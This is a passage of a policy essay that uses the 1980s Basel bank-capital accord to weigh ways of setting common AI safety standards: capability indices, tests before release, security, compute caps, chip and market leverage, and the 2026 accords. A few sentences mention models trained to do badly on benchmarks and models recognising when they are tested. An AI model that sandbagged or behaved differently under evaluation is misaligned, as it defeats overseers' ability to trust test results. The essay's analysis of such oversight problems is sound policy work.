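An index of overall capability merges the results of many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. A simple average would not work, because developers test different models on different benchmarks, and old benchmarks become too easy. Ho and colleagues estimate a capability *C* for each model and a difficulty *D* for each benchmark on the same scale:

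predicted score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

Here *a* is how sharply scores on the benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability *C* equals the benchmark's difficulty *D* should score 50%, and if *a*(*C* − *D*) is 2, it should score 88%. A computer finds the values of *a*, *C* and *D* that best fit all the known scores, so two models can be compared even if they were never tested on the same benchmark. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses this method.

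Epoch AI's capability score is useful for following trends but too imprecise for a legal limit. *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro 154, with a plausible range of 151.5 to 158.4. If a law set the limit at 155, nobody could tell from this estimate whether the model had crossed it.

The size of a step on the scale also depends on the statistical model. In *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, Gregory Lewis compares the index to IQ, where going from 85 to 100 is not really the same improvement as going from 115 to 130. A limit ten points above today's best AI model might therefore allow a small advance or a large one.

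The choice of benchmarks matters too. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reports that benchmarks with long records lean towards programming and mathematics. A model could have a modest overall score and still be unusually good at helping someone make a biological weapon. Testers are also running out of tasks that are hard enough. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that METR found Claude Mythos Preview could do tasks of "at least" 16 hours, near the upper end of what METR could measure.

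A developer that wanted a low score could test its model without useful tools, or train it to do badly on the benchmarks. An equal limit on capability would remove a careless developer's advantage, but it would also restrict careful developers. Banks under the accord could keep growing if they raised more capital, but a developer at a capability limit could not improve its model, however careful it was, unless the rule allowed a higher limit for developers with better safeguards.

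### Tests before release

Governments could instead require every developer to test for particular dangers before releasing a model. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes one demanding kind of test. Researchers ask novices to carry out a safe simulation of the main steps in a biological attack, some with the model's help and some without, and compare how many in each group succeed.

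Testing how well people do a dangerous task with and without the model measures danger far more directly than compute does, but a small trial can be inconclusive. Suppose 10 of 50 people succeed without the model and 18 of 50 succeed with it. The success rate rises from 20% to 36%, but the margin of error on that 16-point difference is about 17 points, so the model may have made no difference. Larger trials cost more and take longer, which matters to a company that fears losing its lead.

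A developer could also put little effort into bringing out a model's abilities during testing, or test an early version and improve it afterwards. Pachocki expects models to become better at recognising when they are being tested, which would make good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of how they behave in use.

Outside evaluators can reduce some of these problems if they have enough access. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR studied how much AI was accelerating research at the company. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because that evidence could have helped rival developers. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made these redactions. A bank supervisor also keeps what it learns confidential, but it has legal powers over every bank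 in its country and can compare their records, whereas an evaluator that works by invitation may see only one company's.

A common test would delay every developer by a similar amount, which would remove part of the advantage of skipping the test. But the rule would also need a pass mark. Otherwise a developer could get an alarming result and release the model anyway.

### Security against theft

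Security is the candidate most like capital in one respect, because it is a protection that a developer pays for and can have more or less of. RAND defines five security levels by which attackers a developer could probably stop, from amateurs to the most capable governments.

Inspectors can check a developer's locks, software and access records, and can hire people to attempt a break-in. However, a failed attempt does not prove that a better attacker would fail. A developer might also have strong protection around the computers that store a model but let too many employees or AI agents use them.

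Developers already have a commercial reason to protect their models, which are expensive to build and could be stolen. But the public would lose more from the theft of a dangerous model than its developer would, so developers will probably spend too little on security if left to decide for themselves. A common security level would stop rivals from saving money and time by protecting their models less. It would not prevent customers from misusing a model, or a model from escaping its developer's control.

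### Published plans

A published safety framework, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, is the easiest thing to compare because anyone can read it. It is harder to know whether a company follows its framework, which is why SB 53 protects employees who report serious dangers.

Such plans describe a company's procedures more than how safe it is. The same is true of the voluntary accord that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed at the White House on 29 September 2026 (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. Two companies could have equally good audits of very different safeguards, and the one with weaker safeguards would keep its advantage, as it can under SB 53.

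### The nearest thing to a capital ratio

A capital ratio divides a bank's protection, its capital, by a measure of its risk, its assets. For AI developers, filters and security are the protection, while compute, model loss and capability indices are attempts to measure the risk. Banks measure both capital and assets in money, so $4 million of capital can absorb $4 million of losses. AI protection and risk have no common unit, so a regulator can't calculate how much more security a model needs if it scores ten points higher on a capability index.

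The measure closest in form to a capital ratio is the share of computing power a company uses to make its models more capable. Larsen and Dean propose in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026) that companies regularly disclose how they divide their compute and that an independent auditor check the figures. In their example, a company uses 64% of its compute for capability research, 19% for serving customers and 4% for other research, such as safety.

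They would then cap the capability share. A developer that limited itself to 15% would have less than a quarter of the research compute of an equally large rival at 64%, so it would have good reason to fear acting alone. A common cap would remove that disadvantage. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (AI rapidly improving itself) by a year.

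The cap would not equalise companies of different sizes. A developer with ten times as many chips could still do ten times as much research, just as a large bank can lend more than a small one at the same capital ratio. The cap also limits only the pace of development, so a company could stay below 15% and still sell a dangerous model without any filters.

The companies would also argue about which work counts as capability research. Research that makes a model more reliable can make it both safer and more useful, and a company near its cap would want to call that safety research. *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) suggests counting doubtful work as capability research, since wrongly excluding it would do more harm than wrongly including it. The strict ratio of 1983 similarly left out every disputed form of capital.

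Developers could borrow more from that framework by publishing a strict figure that includes all doubtful work and a looser one that leaves it out, without first agreeing on a definition or a cap. Anthropic has taken a step in this direction with *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which reports how the company divides its compute, how much of its AI research is done by AI and how well people oversee its AI agents. The company plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations verify such figures.

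Even with comparable figures, developers would have to use judgement to set the cap. The Basel Committee chose 8% without calculating likely losses, so developers could agree on a rough number too. But the Committee knew that a bank with more capital could survive larger losses, whereas a lower share of compute for capability research only gives people more time to make AI safe. How much safer it becomes depends on how they use that time.

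## What could bring reluctant countries into a common AI standard?

A government that expects to gain from looser safeguards can refuse a common standard, even if everyone agrees on what to measure. Japan accepted a common capital ratio in 1987 largely because its banks feared losing access to New York and London. Countries making a similar threat over AI would need to control something the reluctant country wants and cannot easily get elsewhere. They would also have to supply it if the country complied, or the country would gain nothing by agreeing.

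### Access to large markets

The closest thing to the threat of 1987 is a law that covers every model sold in a large market, wherever the developer is based. Under the European Union's AI Act, an American or Chinese company that sells a general-purpose model in Europe has the same duties as a European one, including testing and protecting models above the Act's compute threshold.

Rules for a large market can also spread beyond it. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of the EU's privacy law. Apple, Facebook, Google and Microsoft adopted the EU's privacy policy to keep access to European customers, and the law affected company policies and government regulation in at least 120 countries.

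A developer's incentive to comply with a market's rules depends on how much it earns there and on whether it can limit its compliance to that market. Suppose a developer makes 20% of its profit in Europe, and the safeguards Europe requires would cost it 5% of its profit in each market where it applied them. Applying them only in Europe would cost it 1% of its total profit and preserve the other 19%. Applying them everywhere would cost it 5%, which is still less than the 20% it would lose by leaving. But if Europe demanded a limit on research that cost the developer 30% of its worldwide profit, it would lose less by leaving.

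A bank's capital ratio covers the whole bank, so a Japanese bank could not keep a ratio of 8% in London and 3% in Tokyo. Some AI safeguards are easier to confine to one place. A developer could block requests for help with weapons in Europe and answer them elsewhere, and Europeans would still be in danger from a weapon made abroad. Protection against theft is harder to limit to one region, because a thief needs to steal only one copy of the model. A law on sales does less to constrain a model that a developer uses only in its own research.

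Market access is therefore most useful as leverage over developers that want to sell everywhere, including the leading American companies. It gives less leverage over Chinese developers, which can rely on a very large home market.

Stauffacher (2026) points out in *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* that several leading Chinese models also have open weights. Europe cannot shut out a company that sells nothing there, and anyone in Europe can download its model. Regulators could still forbid European cloud companies from hosting the model and businesses from building on it. That would keep the model out of most commercial products, but a criminal with enough computers could still run it.

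### Chips and cloud services

Chips look like a stronger means of pressure, because frontier developers need huge numbers of advanced chips and only a few companies can make them. The United States already restricts their export to China. It and other supplier countries could also block exports to any country without an adequate AI safety law.

Japanese banks threatened in 1987 could keep their access by meeting the ratio, but under the present American controls even a Chinese developer with excellent safeguards could not buy the restricted chips, because Washington wants to keep them out of China altogether. The controls may slow Chinese developers without giving them any reason to be more careful. Trager and colleagues expected that meeting a safety standard would probably be necessary but not sufficient for buying chips, since export restrictions already depended on other considerations.

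The United States could instead offer chips in return for safeguards that it could verify. Few American politicians would support this now. At a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 3 December 2026, the Republican chairman, Tim Scott, said of chips going to China, "that door must be slammed shut" (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Elizabeth Warren, the committee's leading Democrat, wants stricter AI regulation at home but was equally opposed to letting China's military benefit from American technology.

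A seller also cannot take chips back if the buyer later drops its safeguards. Renting out computing power through the cloud would be easier to reverse, because the provider can end a customer's access at any time. Scott treated this kind of remote access as a loophole, and cited reports that Chinese developers were using American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. If the US government ever wanted to bargain with Chinese developers, it could threaten to end that access.

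The hearing also showed that smugglers evade such controls. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, told Scott, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that this was the first time he had acknowledged that smugglers were getting the company's advanced chips into China. Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, reports that Huang also maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls.

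In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang added that "no company alone can stop smuggling". Nvidia has developed technology to help detect it and has created a board committee on export controls. Huang also said he believed Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them to China. That claim covers only what Nvidia believed about its customers, so a large number of chips could still have reached China.

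Even a little smuggling matters. A thousand smuggled chips that each perform 10^15 operations per second, running at 40% of that speed, would reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations in about 290 days. Keeping up with the leaders would take many times more chips, and a data centre of that size is hard to hide because it uses so much electricity. Chip controls are therefore better at slowing a country's leading developers than at preventing anyone there from training a dangerous model.

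Trager and colleagues suggest giving each chip a unique number and recording who owns it. They also suggest licensing data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. To keep its licence, an operator would have to account for every chip it bought and refuse to serve unlicensed AI developers. This would make smuggling and remote access harder, but only in countries that enforced it.

Pressure through chips also weakens if the target country learns to make its own. Huang told the senators that America is best served when the world builds its AI infrastructure on American technology. Nvidia would profit from that, but he has a point, because a country that depends on American chips has more to lose by refusing a safety standard than one that can replace them.

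### Certifying whole countries

Trager and colleagues propose using access to markets and chips as incentives. States would found an International AI Organization to certify countries that had adopted minimum safety rules and could enforce them. Members would refuse to import goods that relied on AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries chips and other inputs.

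Much of this is borrowed from aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits how well each state oversees its airlines, but leaves punishment to governments. If the United States finds that a country falls short of the standards, it can bar that country's airlines from flying to the US. China and the EU have related policies, so a country that wants its airlines to fly to the largest markets has to meet at least some of the standards.

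Another model is the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an international body that sets standards against money laundering. It checks whether a country has the required laws and whether its authorities enforce them effectively. Such an audit might have caught the weakness in how Japan applied the Basel accord. Japanese banks had to meet the 8% requirement, but supervisors let them hide bad loans.

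Trager and colleagues sketch a version in which each country would license AI developers, large data centres, and models trained with more than about 10^24 operations. National regulators would inspect the companies, so an American developer would not have to show its secrets to foreign officials. A country too small to run its own inspections could ask the international organisation to do them.

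The proposal would also require members to write the trade restrictions into their own laws. International agreements often fail because each member hopes another will bear the cost of punishing a violator. If the restrictions were already law, a government would have to make an effort to avoid enforcing them.

The scheme could work well on a medium-sized country whose companies want to sell AI abroad. Suppose meeting the standard would cost such a country the equivalent of 25% of its AI export earnings, and members buy 40% of those exports. The country does better by joining. But if a member that buys 20% of the exports leaves, the remaining members buy only 20%, and the country does better outside. If it then leaves too, membership becomes less valuable for the next country. Trager and colleagues warn of a cascade like this if a key state left, and think a few large markets could set it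 off.

The United States and China could each greatly weaken the scheme by staying out, and it would put less pressure on them than on smaller countries because both have large home markets. The authors accept that the most powerful states have diverging interests in AI regulation, and that some might use inspections to learn their rivals' secrets. They suggest reserving seats on the governing board for the countries with the most advanced AI, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear technology.

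Software is also much harder to turn away at a border than an aircraft. A customs officer cannot tell from a toy whether its designer used an uncertified AI model. Manufacturers could keep records of the AI they used, as sellers of sustainably harvested timber record where the wood came from, but inspectors would have trouble checking those records. People can also download an open-weight model from another country without buying it.

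A government that disliked the safety rules could also avoid them by taking over a developer's most advanced work in the name of national security. The proposal covers civilian AI and excludes systems built under direct state authority for military or intelligence purposes.

### Proposals that take banking as a model

Several people have proposed banking regulation as a model for AI, but they mostly mean the rules that followed the 2008 financial crisis.

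Stauffacher, writing for the ICT4Peace Foundation in Geneva, models a binding AI treaty on the agreement covering banks whose failure would endanger the whole financial system. Governments agreed on extra capital and closer supervision for those banks and left most other banking rules to each country. Stauffacher would likewise limit the treaty to loss of control over advanced systems and their misuse for biological, cyber or military harm. It would cover systems trained with roughly 10^26 to 10^27 operations that were also far more capable than their predecessors. Some of the most advanced models of 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, so the treaty could miss them unless its members revised the threshold soon.

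Stauffacher proposes attracting countries mainly by offering them access to AI. Poorer countries would get help adapting open models and could share regional computing centres. The nuclear non-proliferation treaty similarly promised peaceful nuclear technology to states that gave up nuclear weapons, though Stauffacher concedes that many of those states think they got too little in return. The offer might win over countries that cannot build frontier models, but the United States and China already have such models and would gain little from it.

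The paper argues that rival countries could agree on obligations based on a system's capability, because these would be the same whoever had built the system. This is close to an appeal to fair competition, although the paper does not name fair competition as a motive for the banking rules or discuss the Japanese banks. The history of the Basel accord partly supports the argument. Equal terms made it easier for American regulators to accept a stricter rule, but Japanese banks objected to equal terms because they were doing well under unequal ones.

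Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) responds to a proposal from AI executives at the G7 summit in June. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had called for a standards body led by the United States and working closely with other democracies. The commentary recommends accepting the idea only if governments and civil society take part and the standards are enforceable. It takes as models FATF, which can blacklist countries, and Basel III, the post-2008 capital rules that national regulators enforce.

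The commentary mistakenly states that G7 leaders created the Basel Committee after the 2008 crisis. The Committee was already more than thirty years old, and the mistake makes such a body look much quicker to build than it was.

The Brookings commentary attributes the companies' interest in common standards to their dislike of conflicting national rules, which would split up their market. It does not give fair competition between countries as a reason. A company that worried only about conflicting rules, and not about being undercut by a careless rival, would be satisfied with weak rules as long as they were the same everywhere.

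One case study of the Basel accords, written to inform standards for AI and biosecurity, names the fear of thinly capitalised Japanese banks as a reason for American pressure. Its main lesson, though, is that lasting standards need years of consultation and a shared view of the problem. It therefore questions pushing for a Basel-style AI standard before people agree more about the dangers, and it notes that AI rules must also deal with malicious users. Consultation mattered in Basel, but it produced no minimum capital ratio until the United States and Britain put pressure on the other countries.

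### What governments had agreed by December 2026

No AI agreement so far penalises a country for staying out. The United States has also been reluctant to bind its own developers. In his order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, President Trump told officials to design a voluntary framework for testing models. Under the framework, a developer can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models the framework covers, using a classified test of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. Under the order's terms, nothing in this part authorises mandatory licensing.

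Officials finalised the White House framework for testing AI models in August but did not release it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was still secret in mid-October. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls it a "de facto" licensing system and notes that outsiders did not know which models it covered or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with other governments. A ban on sharing would be a serious obstacle to a common standard, because other countries could not test American models before release.

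The United States has discussed a narrower agreement with China. In May, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists and other rogue actors, according to GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026). Both governments have an interest in this, as nuclear powers do in keeping nuclear weapons from others. The protocol would not make the two countries' AI developers equally careful towards each other. It would also be hard to reconcile with publishing those models' weights, since terrorists can download them too.

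Other governments want to go further. In September the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). A week later, six American companies signed their voluntary accord at the White House. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

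On 9 November, President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted the meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway as signers. The declaration was still open to others, and a list published the next day in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral also signed.

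*AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the declaration, although Bessent took part in the discussions. The signers promised to work on a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to publish findings in a standard format. Developers promised to be able to shut down their models, including during training and internal use, and to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The declaration sets no common limit on risk.

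Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported. Britain wants to take international AI standards to the G20 group of large economies in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026). LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that in early December Google joined Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia and Microsoft in signing ten principles that followed a meeting with King Charles III in Scotland. Google's absence from the Paris Call therefore does not mean that it rejects all such pledges.

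### Why the pressure of 1987 is hard to repeat

Japan was an American ally as well as a competitor. The US government wanted to restrain Japanese banks but did not want to weaken Japan itself, so Japan could reasonably believe that its banks would keep their access if they met the standard. China has much less reason to trust such an offer. But the need to borrow dollars in London, not friendship, persuaded the Japanese banks, and a rival can depend on foreign supplies as much as an ally can.

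The United States, the country with the most leverage, is also in a different position now. In 1987 it was asking for a common rule. In 2026 it is home to most of the leading developers and to Nvidia, but it has not signed the Paris Call. The reluctant country may therefore be the United States, and the signers could put pressure on it mainly by restricting access to their markets. That threat would be hard to believe, as in the exclusion game, because shutting out the best American models would deprive the signers' own companies of tools that competitors elsewhere could still use.

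The stakes are also higher than they were for banks, which could hope to win back any customers they lost under a common capital ratio. Scott told the hearing that the AI race "is not simply about market share", and spoke of preserving American dominance for generations. A government that expects the winner to gain a lasting military advantage may refuse a rule that could leave it in second place, even if the rule is the same for everyone.

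This objection is much stronger against a limit on the pace of research than against a filter that stops AI from helping terrorists. The GCSP article finds that governments with very different political systems share worries about cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and AI that escapes human control. It also finds that South Korean rules, a Chinese standards framework and a draft American bill all use thresholds of about 10^26 operations. Governments could therefore agree on some safeguards without settling who should lead in AI. But sharing these worries is easy, and the article gives no example of a government accepting a real disadvantage because of them.

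The Basel Committee's members, including Japan, had also met regularly for more than a decade and compared their definitions of capital before they negotiated a minimum. The Paris Call gives a similar technical role to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of government testing bodies that could make countries' results comparable. But bank supervisors could usually order banks in their own countries to raise capital, whereas the American framework for testing AI depends on developers' consent.

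The accord took four years and eight months from the 1983 Act, and banks then had another four and a half years to comply fully. Most of the negotiating time passed before anyone put serious pressure on Japan. After Washington and London announced their pact, the Committee finished in eighteen months. A credible threat could speed up an AI agreement too, though the Committee moved quickly partly because its members had already done much of the technical work. Guterres is asking for a framework in less time than that final stage took.

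A smaller group of countries could start sooner. Trager and colleagues suggest beginning with a few countries and adding others later, because a working agreement gives outsiders a reason to negotiate. The British and American pact had this effect on Japan. But that pact covered the two main financial centres, whereas an AI group without the United States would lack most of the frontier developers and much of the control over chips.

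### Governments that may want outside pressure

A country's government is sometimes less reluctant than its companies. Japan's Ministry of Finance had tried and failed to make the country's banks hold more capital, so foreign pressure gave it power it wanted. Some officials in the United States and China may be in a similar position over AI.

The best evidence comes from the American executive order, which the White House had planned to sign on 21 May but postponed over concerns that it could hurt American competitiveness, according to *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, a summary by the law firm Taft. The first version would have given the government 90 days to review a model, and the final one gives it up to 30. If China and other countries had required a 90-day review of their own developers, the objection would have been much weaker. The White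 House shortened the review in 2026, whereas American bank regulators who faced a similar objection in 1986 went to London to find a partner.

In China, the Shanghai AI Lab and the safety organisation Concordia have published a framework that requires tests for extreme dangers before a model is released, and a national standards committee has moved in the same direction. People in these institutions might welcome a foreign requirement that helped them persuade Chinese companies to be careful. But the Chinese frameworks are much weaker evidence of what Beijing would accept than scholars have of what Japan's ministry wanted, which they know from interviews with its officials and from the targets Japanese banks failed to meet. Chinese officials would also find it harder than Japanese ones to be seen giving in to American pressure. A UN framework, or a standard that China had helped to write,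 would be easier for them to defend at home.

In the United States, pressure could also come from Congress, as it did in 1983. Warren told the hearing that "we need to rein in unlimited development of artificial intelligence" and promised to fight for this in the next Congress. A Republican and a Democrat in the House had already published a 269-page draft bill on AI in June. If Congress passed a strict law, American developers would have the same reason the banks had to demand that foreign rivals follow it too. Washington would then have a reason to offer China something in return for safeguards, which it does not do under its current chip controls.
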